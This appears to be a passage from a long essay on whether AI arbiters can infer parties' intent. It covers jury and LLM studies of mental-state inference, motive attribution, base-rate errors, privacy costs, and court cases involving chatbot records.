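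In one of these cases, somebody charged about $60 to a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised the payment. The older version treated this as strong evidence of fraud. The newer one also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove his case and had not done so. Lawyers could defend either approach to the burden of proof. The customer lost because a software update had replaced the first approach with the second, and neither he nor Lemon had any say in the update.

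### Whose observer a model represents

A model's "reasonable observer" reflects both the people who wrote its training text, weighted towards common opinions, and the company that trained it to be helpful and inoffensive. Arbel suspects that this training by the company is why the models saw so little consent in the story about reward points. The observer may also draw on textbooks and statutes that few members of the public have read. Evidence from Patel and colleagues suggests that its answers are slightly closer to those of older, educated white men than to other people's, but not by enough to say that it represents them.

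Legal tests usually call for a more specific observer. In the thumbs-up case, the court asked what the emoji would have meant to someone who knew how the two men did business. An arbiter could tell a model to answer as such a person, but Arbel warns that simulations become less reliable as the simulated group narrows, and may fall back on stereotypes. His personas brought the models closer to people on cost but moved them further away on custom.

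An arbitration provider could use several models instead of one, as Kleros proposes. Kleros has a commercial interest in panels, but the idea is sensible when models lean in different directions. It helps much less when they lean the same way. If a hundred models all answer "24 hours", 99 of them add nothing. At a mock trial reported in UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberated together and unanimously acquitted a teenager whom a real judge had found guilty. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because they may have shared blind spots.

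Designers might instead adjust how a model weighs the facts. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of AI-written answers, both overall and on qualities such as clarity and detail. Even when two models preferred different answers, they usually agreed about which answer had more of a given quality, so they disagreed partly about how much each quality counted. Setting new weights raised the models' average agreement with a chosen set of judgments from 66% to 72%. Nobody has shown that this works for legal disputes. If it did, a provider could reduce the exaggerated effect of custom on negligence decisions, but the provider would have to say openly how much custom should count.

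The choice of observer matters more when one model decides many cases. Human judges also have leanings, but these differ, and a judge who is too generous to employers affects only the workers who come before that judge. If a single model treated a twelve-month ban on working for competitors as reasonable, it could do so for every worker whose case it decided. Wide disagreement among people about what is reasonable also gives an arbiter grounds for treating a case as close, and a model that gives the same answer every time does not show that disagreement.

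Uniformity also has advantages, because similar cases would get similar results and people could plan around them. Holmes wanted specific rules for the same reason, but he meant rules that people could read and argue about. Nobody enacted the models' $50 permit price, and it came to light only because researchers asked. The figure could also change with the next model version, so two contractors who left identical trenches open a month apart might get different rulings even though neither the law nor trade practice had changed.

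## How accurately people and AI systems infer intent

An arbiter applying a subjective standard must do more than predict what most people would have thought. The argument for giving an AI that job usually assumes that it would infer intent better than a judge or jury can. Testing that assumption first requires knowing how accurately people infer intent.

### How jurors sort states of mind

Jurors in most American states may have to decide which of the Model Penal Code's four guilty states of mind a defendant had, and the sentence can depend on their answer. In Colorado, for example, a person who kills knowingly can face sixteen to forty-eight years in prison, while one who kills recklessly may not go to prison (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020, *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*).

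In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can tell the Code's four states of mind apart. They wrote thirty short plots in which a man named John causes some harm. Each plot had five versions, one for each state and one in which John is blameless. The versions differed only in one sentence about what John was thinking. In one plot, he drops some planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he leaves the planks there to get on with his carpentry, although he knows there is a substantial risk that somebody will hit them.

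In the sorting experiment, 201 people each read thirty of these stories, with the legal definitions in front of them, and chose the definition that fitted John best. They recognised blamelessness 88% of the time and purpose 78%, but knowledge only 50%, negligence 48% and recklessness 40%. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

Shen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people can distinguish negligence well, based mainly on another experiment in which people rated how much punishment John deserved. Average ratings for purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct differed clearly. Ratings for knowing and reckless conduct differed significantly in only six of the thirty plots, and in one of those six people punished recklessness more. Showing people the legal definitions did not help. Even those who had sorted at least 75% of their stories correctly did not punish knowledge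 significantly more than recklessness.

People struggled with the categories even though the stories in this experiment told them what John was thinking. The experiment therefore hardly tested their ability to infer mental states. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real witnesses do not testify that a defendant was consciously aware of a substantial risk.

Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding Guilty Minds*, made people work from circumstances instead. They used nine alleged crimes, all of which depended on what John knew about some fact. In one of them, border guards find cocaine in his car. John's uncle, who spends time with drug dealers, has given him something to carry from Mexico. The versions of the story give John different reasons for suspicion:

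- John opens the bag, looks inside and puts it in the car.
- His uncle pays him $100 to take the bag. John's sister doubts that it is a birthday present, and his uncle says with a wink that it is just coffee.
- His uncle hands him a gift-wrapped box and says it is a birthday present for a friend.
- His uncle breaks into the car at night and hides the cocaine while John is asleep.

Ginther and colleagues intended these versions to suggest knowledge, recklessness, negligence and blamelessness respectively. The table shows how often people chose the intended state of mind in each experiment. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the earlier stories were about John's awareness of the harm he would cause.

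| Intended state of mind | Story states it (2011) | Reader infers it (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | not tested |
| Knowledge | 50% | 81% |
| Recklessness | 40% | 40% |
| Negligence | 48% | 53% |
| Blamelessness | 88% | 74% |

In the later results, 28% of people chose knowledge and 30% chose negligence for the versions meant to suggest recklessness, like the one with the wink. Ginther and colleagues count both answers as plausible because the story leaves open what John really thought, so the results are more encouraging than they look. They conclude that people with little or no training apply the Code largely as its drafters assumed.

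Another finding is more worrying. In some versions, John thought there was a good chance of drugs in the bag, which is recklessness. When people only had to name his state of mind, 18% said he *knew*. That rose to 33% when they first had to decide whether he was guilty under a statute that required knowledge. About 80% of people convicted reckless defendants under such statutes, the same proportion as when the statute mentioned no state of mind. They seem to have thought that John deserved conviction and adjusted their view of what he knew to fit.

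An AI arbiter could guard against this more easily than a jury. A provider could have one session decide what John knew without seeing the rule and another apply the rule to that finding, whereas a human judge who already knows the rule cannot forget it.

Jurors' confusion also raises the question of whether knowledge and recklessness are different states of mind. Jones and colleagues scanned forty people's brains while they decided, for money, whether to carry imaginary briefcases past imaginary guards. One briefcase in each round held contraband, so people who saw a single briefcase knew what was in it, while people who saw several knew only that there was a risk. Their brain activity differed between the two conditions, which suggests that the law's distinction is real even if jurors apply it badly. Like other brain scans, these cannot show what somebody was thinking on an earlier day.

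### What AI models can tell about other people's beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to track what other people believe, know and want "theory of mind". They often test children for it with a false-belief story, in which a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. A child who understands that beliefs can be false will expect the character to look in the original place.

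*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief stories and beat them at interpreting irony. Critics replied that GPT-4 had probably seen the tests in training. Another researcher found that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children on forty newly written false-belief tasks.

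Small changes to a story could also mislead the models. In one classic test, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe this. Later work showed that many such errors disappeared if the story stated that she could see through the bag. The models may therefore have been better at reasoning about beliefs than at working out what a person could see. An arbiter needs to do both, because the parties to a real dispute rarely spell out what each of them could see.

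Newer models do well on the simple tests. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 90% on one that used stories of about forty words. But Yang and colleagues suspected that asking directly what a character believes prompts a model to reason about beliefs.

Their own test therefore never mentions beliefs. It consists of 500 short stories, each giving the reader a fact that the main character cannot know. In one, a man named Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. Rufus stops beside an injured person deep in the bushes. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The model has to say whether Mark will look for Rufus or phone for an ambulance.

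Claude 4.5 Opus chose the right action in 69% of the stories, Gemini 3 Pro in 67% and GPT-5.4 in 61%, when guessing would give 50%. People scored 92%, but that figure comes from only two people who answered fifty questions each. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason made almost no difference, but telling the models to keep track of what each character knew raised scores by about fifteen percentage points on average and the best score to 85%. Many of the errors therefore seem to occur because models do not check who knows what unless asked. Some may also occur because, in fiction, a detail such as an injured stranger in the bushes usually matters to the plot.

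This weakness could decide the trench dispute. Suppose an arbiter has read a note in which the homeowner told her chatbot that she was only done with arguing, and the contractor never saw that note. A model that confuses its own knowledge with his would wrongly conclude that he understood her. Human judges can make the same mistake, but a provider can at least instruct a model to list what each party had seen and only then decide.

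Yang and colleagues also asked models to spot stories in which a character acts on knowledge they could not have, a task that resembles noticing when a witness knows more than they should. Claude 4.5 Opus was right 68% of the time and people 76%. Gemini 3 Pro caught 86% of the faulty stories but also rejected nearly three-quarters of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 accepted 93% of the sound stories but caught only 27% of the faulty ones. Gemini and GPT-5.4 had similar overall scores, 57% and 60%, but if they made the same errors with witnesses, Gemini would accuse most of the honest ones and GPT-5.4 would believe most of the dishonest ones.

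An arbiter that holds a hearing also has to find out what people think by questioning them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested a similar skill in o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. The player had to persuade a simple computer program to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by telling it facts about them. The program chose whichever proposal best suited its assigned values, given the facts it had. Telling it every fact led it to choose the wrong proposal, so the player had to find out its values and which facts it already had.

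When the player could see this information on the screen, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and people in 22%. When the player had to ask for it, o3 succeeded in 6% and people in 29%. In those games, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that weak planning, or the fact that the program never volunteered information, might explain the result, as might a poor grasp of other minds.

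People then took over the program's role. With the information hidden, o3 now succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%, though that difference could be due to chance. A model can evidently influence people well without first working out what they think, so a party's impression that an AI arbiter understood them is weak evidence that it did.

All the models in these experiments have successors, which may well score higher. A single instruction had a large effect, which suggests that there was room for quick improvement.

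### Why a whistleblower spoke up

To decide whether a party acted in bad faith, an arbiter may have to infer why the party acted as well as what it knew. More recent models have been tested on inferring motives. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared the motives that AI models attribute to a whistleblower with those that people attributed in earlier experiments by Brotzeller and colleagues.

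In one story, an insurance employee called Stephan learns that his colleagues have given customers misleading advice. He either keeps quiet or reports it to his company, to the regulator or to a newspaper. In the original experiment, 201 people wrote why they thought he had acted that way. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" a hundred times for each version of the story. They also tried adding a sentence that either gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues or, as a control, said he had moved an armchair in his apartment. A motive counted as hostile if Stephan wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

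| Motive named | People | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility, across the four versions | 8.5–16.3% | 0–1% |
| Hostility, with the armchair added | not asked | 0–7% |
| Hostility, with a grudge added | not asked | 55–93% |
| Duty, when he told the company or the regulator | 72–74% | 35% |
| Concern for others, when he told the company | 49% | 87% |
| Self-interest, when he kept quiet | 81% | 100% |

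Gemma could therefore name a hostile motive but almost never did without an explicit reason. The experiment can't show whether Gemma relied too much on the grudge, because no human participants read the version that included it.

Larger models showed the same tendency when they rated motives on a six-point scale. They read about Dr Bauer, who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services the colleague never provided. When Bauer reported the fraud, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all rated his concern for others higher than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points. They rated his self-interest lower by 0.10 to 1.46 points, and his wish to harm others lower by 0.08 to 1.71. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged him more charitably than people did, so the pattern is not specific to one company's training. The differences varied widely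 in size, and the smallest were close to zero.

Gemma's ratings were not always more favourable than people's. When Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated his sense of duty and his concern for others lower than people did. Like people, it rated his hostility highest when he went to the press.

A model that gives a charitable rating might have detected hostility internally and left it out of its answer, perhaps because its training discouraged accusations, or it might have detected very little hostility to begin with. To find out which, Wu and Shi used linear probes, simple statistical tools that look for a particular pattern in a model's internal activity. They trained a probe for each motive on accounts of seventy everyday events, varying the person's motive within each event. They then compared Gemma's rating with its internal activity just before it answered. On their scale, 1 is the level for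 texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite one.

When Bauer told the clinic's compliance office, the probe of Gemma's internal activity measured hostility at 0.10 and Gemma's rating was −0.02, a difference that could be due to chance. The probe measured duty at 0.69 and concern for others at 0.05, while Gemma's ratings were 1.18 and 0.79. Gemma detected little malice, so its answers do not seem to have concealed any suspicion of it. They rated Bauer's good motives higher than its internal activity supported.

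The difference affects how a developer might correct the bias. If a model exaggerates virtue only in its answers, a developer can compare those answers with human ones and scale them down. Pushing the model to mention malice more often would be riskier, since it would then make accusations with little basis. Wu and Shi also tried altering Gemma's internal activity. Shifting it towards a hostile motive raised the ratings for hostility and self-interest to human levels, but pushed the rating for concern for others further from people's. No single shift reproduced the whole human pattern.

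These internal findings come from one model with 12 billion parameters. The method needs access to a model's inner workings, so Wu and Shi could not check whether Claude's ratings have the same cause. A probe can also miss information that the model stores in some other form.

The study measures how far models differ from people, not how often either is wrong. Stephan and Bauer are fictional, so there is no true motive to check the answers against. The people who suspected spite may have been shrewd or merely cynical. If real whistleblowers seldom act out of spite, Gemma's answers could be more accurate than theirs.

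The difference could still change results when the evidence is thin. A model that tends toward charitable explanations might infer that the contractor left the trench open because he thought the homeowner had sent him away. If the file mentioned an old quarrel over an unpaid bill, the same model might infer that he wanted revenge. The quarrel would be relevant, but an arbiter should be able to explain why it gave the quarrel so much weight.

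### When a bad result looks intended

Models can also infer intent too readily. Suppose the contractor diverts a drain to save time, knowing that the water will ruin the neighbour's vegetables but not caring. Suppose instead he knows that the water will save the vegetables from a drought, and again doesn't care. People tend to say that he ruined the vegetables intentionally but not that he saved them intentionally, although his attitude is the same. Philosophers call this the Knobe effect, after Joshua Knobe, who discovered it.

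Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave each model forty stories with harmful side effects and forty with helpful ones, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how intentional each side effect was. They ran the whole set 283 times per model to match the number of people in an earlier study. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

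Before fine-tuning, the models' intentionality ratings for harmful and helpful side effects largely overlapped. Afterwards, all three models rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, and the effect was strongest in Gemma. Fine-tuning is meant to bring models closer to what people want, but here it also seems to have brought them closer to a human quirk. Raimondi and colleagues removed the effect by copying internal activity from the original model into a single critical layer of the fine-tuned one. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so larger ones may behave differently.

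Philosophers disagree about whether the Knobe effect is a mistake or part of what people mean by "intentionally". Either way, it is a problem for an arbiter applying the Model Penal Code, which distinguishes knowledge from purpose regardless of how bad the result is. An arbiter influenced by the effect could find that the contractor intended the damage when the evidence showed only that he expected it.

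The Knobe effect and the charitable tilt concern different questions, so they can both be true. An AI arbiter could assume that the contractor had decent reasons for diverting the drain and still decide that he ruined the vegetables on purpose. The first error would favour him and the second would count against him, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### A detector that is right 90% of the time

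Even an accurate AI detector can make many false accusations of bad faith if bad faith is rare. Suppose one party acted in bad faith in 100 of 1,000 disputes, and the detector is right 90% of the time, whether or not there was bad faith. It would correctly flag 90 of those 100 disputes but also wrongly flag 90 of the other 900, so half of its accusations would be false.

| | Bad faith (100 disputes) | Good faith (900 disputes) |
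|---|---|---|
| Detector flags bad faith | 90 | 90 |
| Detector finds none | 10 | 810 |

The detector flags 180 people, and half of them did nothing wrong. It misjudges 10% of honest people and 10% of those acting in bad faith, but there are 900 honest people and only 100 acting in bad faith. A flag therefore raises the probability of bad faith from 10% to 50%, which would still fall just short of the usual civil standard of proof, that a claim is more likely true than not.

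The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common bad faith is. If 300 of the 1,000 disputes involved bad faith, 79% of the flags would be correct. If only 20 did, about 16% would be. For 90% to be correct at the original rate of 100 in 1,000, the detector would have to wrongly accuse only ten of the 900 honest people while still catching 90 of the 100 dishonest ones.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how useful such a system is. A program that always found good faith would also be right in 900 of these 1,000 disputes, but it would be useless to anyone the other side had cheated. A model that leans strongly toward finding good faith could score highly for much the same reason.

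More evidence helps if it is independent. If the provider ran a second, equally accurate test on the 180 people the detector flagged, and its errors were unrelated to the detector's, it would flag 81 of the dishonest people and only nine of the honest ones. But a second AI model may make the same mistakes as the first, so bank records or a witness would usually add more.

### Why accuracy is so hard to measure

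The 90% in that example is invented, and a real figure would be hard to obtain. To measure how often a system is right, researchers need cases where they already know the correct answer (the ground truth). A doctor who suspects a tumour from a scan can often check with a biopsy, but there is rarely a comparable way to check someone's intent.

A person's own testimony cannot settle what they intended, because they have a stake in the outcome and may have forgotten what they were thinking or never have understood their motives well. Court decisions cannot settle it either, because they record what a judge or jury inferred from the same incomplete evidence. The judge in the thumbs-up case disbelieved Achter's account of what he had meant, and nobody is likely to discover whether the judge was right. A model trained on such decisions would learn to predict what judges and juries decide, including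 any tendency to find that someone knew a fact, when the law requires knowledge, on evidence that they only suspected it.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by setting the correct answer themselves. Shen and colleagues wrote John's state of mind into the story, and Jones and colleagues controlled how many briefcases people saw. This gives a reliable answer but removes most of the uncertainty an arbiter would face. Ginther and colleagues kept more of the uncertainty and had to accept a "best fit" in the doubtful cases. They acknowledge that some readers may doubt that disputable inferences can ever prove that another person knew something.

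Without known answers, nobody can check a system's calibration either, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated arbiter that reports 70% confidence in each of a hundred cases is right in about seventy of them. Two arbiters might reach identical findings, but one might report 55% confidence in its doubtful cases and the other 99%. The parties would need to know which confidence level to believe, especially before a finding of fraud, and only tests on a large set of cases with known answers could show this.

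In some real cases, a recorded call or private message shows what somebody was planning. An arbitration provider could remove that evidence from the file and test whether an AI and a human arbitrator could each infer the plan from everything else. This would be useful, but people who leave a record of their plans to cheat are probably not typical of people who cheat.

Researchers could also pay participants to negotiate a contract by text message and secretly instruct some of them to stall or mislead. They would then know who had acted in bad faith, and could ask other people and AI systems to judge the same messages. Participants following instructions may show different signs of bad faith than someone with a real business to protect, but the experiment would still compare human and AI arbiters directly on the kind of question they might have to decide.

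In some disputes, the person may not have had a clear intent to infer. When the homeowner typed "I'm done", she may have been too angry to decide whether she was ending the argument or the contract. If so, an arbiter that confidently chose either meaning would be wrong, even if it had a perfect record of her thoughts.

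## What inferring intent costs in privacy

The observer standard protects privacy as a side effect. In the fighter jet case, Wood refused to let Leonard investigate what PepsiCo's staff had privately thought of the commercial. If the result had depended on what PepsiCo intended, Leonard would have had a good claim to see its internal memos. A subjective standard makes private records relevant. An AI arbiter also removes a practical limit on using them, because nobody has to pay a lawyer to read ten years of messages.

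### Four costs

Suppose the arbiter in the trench dispute asks both parties for a month of chatbot history. The homeowner's history contains her note that she was only done arguing, along with questions about a medical test and an overdue loan. Even if nobody finds anything interesting in these records, collecting them creates a risk that somebody will leak them or use them for another purpose.

The arbiter may also draw conclusions that are not in the records. A model might conclude from the timing and spelling of the homeowner's messages that she had been drinking when she typed "I'm done". This could be wrong, since both models and people infer states of mind unreliably. But even a correct conclusion intrudes on her privacy, because it reveals something about her that she never chose to write down.

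If the award then says she was drunk, the contractor learns it too, and the public may learn it if either of them takes the award to court.

Using private records to infer intent can make people guarded, mostly people who never have a dispute. Someone who knows that a private note may one day decide a case has a reason not to write it. A diary or chatbot is less useful for thinking if the person using it has to consider how each line would look to an arbiter. Jonathon Penney found some evidence of such caution in *Chilling Effects* (2016). Views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence agencies in June 2013, although reading them was lawful.

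Each kind of privacy loss needs its own safeguard. Good security makes collecting records safer but does not limit what the arbiter concludes from them. A short award can keep those conclusions from the contractor but does not stop the arbiter from drawing them.

Private records also describe other people. The homeowner may have told her chatbot about her sister's divorce, and the contractor may have named an employee he suspects of stealing. The parties can agree to disclose their own secrets, but the sister and the employee haven't agreed and may never find out. In April 2026, a woman who said her ex-boyfriend was stalking her sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The judge ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She had a strong reason to want the logs because she said she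 was in immediate danger, but they were about him, and her claim was against OpenAI.

### What models can work out from ordinary text

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured how much a language model can infer about people from their ordinary posts. They gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as each person's location, income, sex and place of birth. In one example, someone complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make these unusual turns.

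GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human annotators who had studied the profiles supplied the correct answers, so the result mainly shows that the model could find what a patient investigator would, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. The model was less accurate after a standard anonymising tool had processed the comments, but it could still infer a good deal.

Niloofar Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li argued in 2025 that privacy researchers had focused too much on whether models memorise their training data and too little on dangers such as inference. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used models to match pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people. In their most successful test, they identified 68% of the accounts, and 90% of the matches they made were correct. The best older method identified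 almost none at that precision. An arbitration provider therefore can't reliably protect the homeowner's sister by deleting her name from the file.

Models are much worse at working out what people are like. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate personality traits from Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of about 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire answers, where 1 is perfect agreement, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation between people. Newer models may do better. But on this evidence, an arbiter that reads a month of private messages is more likely to find out where the homeowner grew up than what she meant by one angry text. She would lose privacy even if the arbiter didn't learn what it needed.

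### The Palisades Fire trials

On January 1, 2025, a brush fire broke out in the hills above Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles. According to federal prosecutors, it smouldered underground until strong winds revived it on January 7. The resulting Palisades Fire killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of homes. Prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, of lighting the first fire.

Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn't Guilty* (2026) reported after Rinderknecht's first trial that prosecutors had no direct evidence he started the fire. They placed him near the scene and used his digital records to argue that he wanted revenge on society. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that investigators obtained more than 40 search warrants and that the lead agent went through over 8,000 of his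 ChatGPT exchanges. The agent told the jury that Rinderknecht had used the chatbot as a "diary". He had written about climate change, rich people and his own loneliness, and had asked why he was so angry all the time.

The judge, Anne Hwang, tried to limit the use of this material. Before the trial she barred some AI-generated images of a burning city, which the defence called "very, very prejudicial", the Associated Press (2026) reported. But jurors still heard that Rinderknecht had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to draw a city engulfed in flames and floods, and had sworn at it when it objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026). Hwang also told the jurors to treat his ChatGPT records and internet searches as possible evidence of motive, state of mind or intent, but not as evidence that he had started the fire. That distinction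 is hard to keep in mind, because prosecutors wanted to prove a motive mainly to make it more believable that he had started it.

While he was calling 911 to report the fire, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault "if a fire is lit because of your cigarettes". A frightened man who had dropped a cigarette might ask this, and so might a witness wondering how the fire had started. But Rinderknecht recorded his phone's screen while he typed, and prosecutors said he was creating an alibi. If they were right, he wrote the question for investigators to find, and it did not reveal his private thoughts.

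Other records had little to do with that night. The agent said that in the summer of 2025 Rinderknecht wrote messages asking for the address of DoorDash's chief executive and saying he was going to kill him. The messages are alarming, but Rinderknecht wrote them months after the fire, so they are weak evidence of what he intended on New Year's Eve.

The first trial ended on June 26, 2026, with the jury split 10 to 2 in favour of acquittal. One juror who voted not guilty said there was too little proof. She thought Rinderknecht's use of ChatGPT was "just being human", and said she often talked to it too. Laurie Levenson, a professor at Loyola Law School, said in the Daily Journal's *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution* (2026) that prosecutors had assumed the ChatGPT evidence would be very persuasive, but that at least some jurors did not think it showed Rinderknecht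 was responsible.

Hwang set a retrial for October 19. Prosecutors then dropped one of the three charges, and TheWrap's *Palisades Fire Suspect Pleads Not Guilty to Revised Arson Charges* gave a new starting date of November 2. On November 20 the second jury convicted Rinderknecht of both remaining charges. He faces five to twenty years on each and is scheduled to be sentenced on March 17, 2027.

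Prosecutors said less about revenge at the second trial. *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* (Hall, ABC News, 2026) reports that they concentrated on photographs of Rinderknecht's car, phone location data, fire-detection cameras and experts who ruled out fireworks. They still used his passengers' testimony and his texts to his girlfriend to show that he was angry that evening, and still presented the cigarette question as part of an alibi. A juror who had begun deliberations believing Rinderknecht was not guilty told the reporter that the strongest evidence was his own testimony that he was on the hill and nobody else was there.

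Prosecutors won a conviction at the second trial after giving less weight to Rinderknecht's ChatGPT diary, which was some of his most private material, and more to location data. That change may not fully explain the different result, because the juries were also different, and Bill Essayli, the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, said the first jury seemed to have considered matters outside the evidence. But the main questions at both trials were whether Rinderknecht lit the first fire and whether it caused the second, and a record of his resentments could help only indirectly with either.

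Other people lost privacy as well. The first jury heard about angry messages he had sent to a woman who turned him down for New Year's Eve. Investigators looking for phones near the fire also obtained mobile phone mast data on more than 1,000 customers of two networks, nearly all of whom had no connection to the fire.

The case is extreme, but courts are beginning to see more chatbot records. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* count of 12 legal cases that had used chat histories. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes the *Post*'s warning that companies and other opponents in civil cases can seek these records too.

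### Claude and attorney-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential discussions between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, even when those discussions are relevant to a case. Courts lose some good evidence of what people knew and intended, but the privilege exists because people would otherwise be afraid to speak frankly to their lawyers.

Bradley Heppner, a company executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, tried to claim this protection for his exchanges with a chatbot. After learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home. In February 2026 the judge ruled that the government could read them.

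Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, gave three reasons why privilege did not apply:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, and privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined.
2. The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected their messages and could disclose them to others, including in connection with litigation.
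3. Heppner was not seeking legal advice from his lawyers when he wrote to Claude, because they had not told him to use it. Sharing the documents with them later did not make them privileged.

Rakoff considered the third point the closest call. If a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, he said, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent. He also ruled that a separate protection, work product, did not apply. It covers material that a lawyer or the lawyer's agent prepares for a case.

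On the day that Rakoff first announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a plaintiff without a lawyer had used AI tools to prepare the case. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* explains that the court held this did not waive work-product protection, because AI programs are "tools, not persons". The two decisions are at least partly consistent. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* notes that the Michigan court asked whether the plaintiff had disclosed the material to an *adversary*, whereas telling almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege.

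Bridget McCormack, the president of the American Arbitration Association, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, have criticised Rakoff's decision. They argue that a chatbot is not someone a user has a conversation with. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff. His first reason seems sound, since privilege exists to help people use lawyers. His second is less convincing as a description of how people behave, because many users treat a chatbot as a diary and have never read its privacy policy. Rakoff asked what confidentiality Heppner could *reasonably* have expected, so he used an observer standard to decide whether the government could read Heppner's private thoughts.

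Heppner's exchanges may also be weak evidence of his intent. He wrote them while preparing his defence, well after the alleged fraud, so they might mainly show which explanations he thought would work. Similarly, if the contractor asked a chatbot for the best argument that he had believed the contract was over, the answer would not show an arbiter whether he believed it when he left the trench open.

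### What European law restricts

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including opinions about them. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers were the candidate's personal data. An arbiter's finding that the homeowner was only angry would therefore probably be her personal data, even if wrong. This reasoning does not extend to the arbiter's view of the law, because the court held in *YS* (2014) that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data.

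The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive facts such as health, religion and sexual orientation. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU Court of Justice applied these rules to facts that a reader could infer, because publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. But the GDPR allows people to use sensitive data when they need it to make or defend a legal claim, so it does not generally forbid an arbiter from inferring intent. It does restrict how much data the arbiter may collect and how long a provider may keep it.

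Article 22 is a bigger obstacle to a fully automated arbiter because it restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects. Where such a decision depends on a contract or on explicit consent, the person must be able to get human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A human signature may not be enough to avoid these rules. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the court treated an automated credit score as a decision in its own right when a lender relied heavily on it. An arbitrator who signed whatever an AI drafted might be in much the same position as that lender.

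Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, but not from the content of ordinary text. Outside those settings, the Act classes systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data as high-risk. An arbiter that inferred nervousness from the contractor's face during a video hearing would fall under this rule, but one that inferred it from his texts would not.

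The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges interpret facts and apply the law, or does similar work in alternative dispute resolution. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight. A person affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027.

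### Freedom of thought

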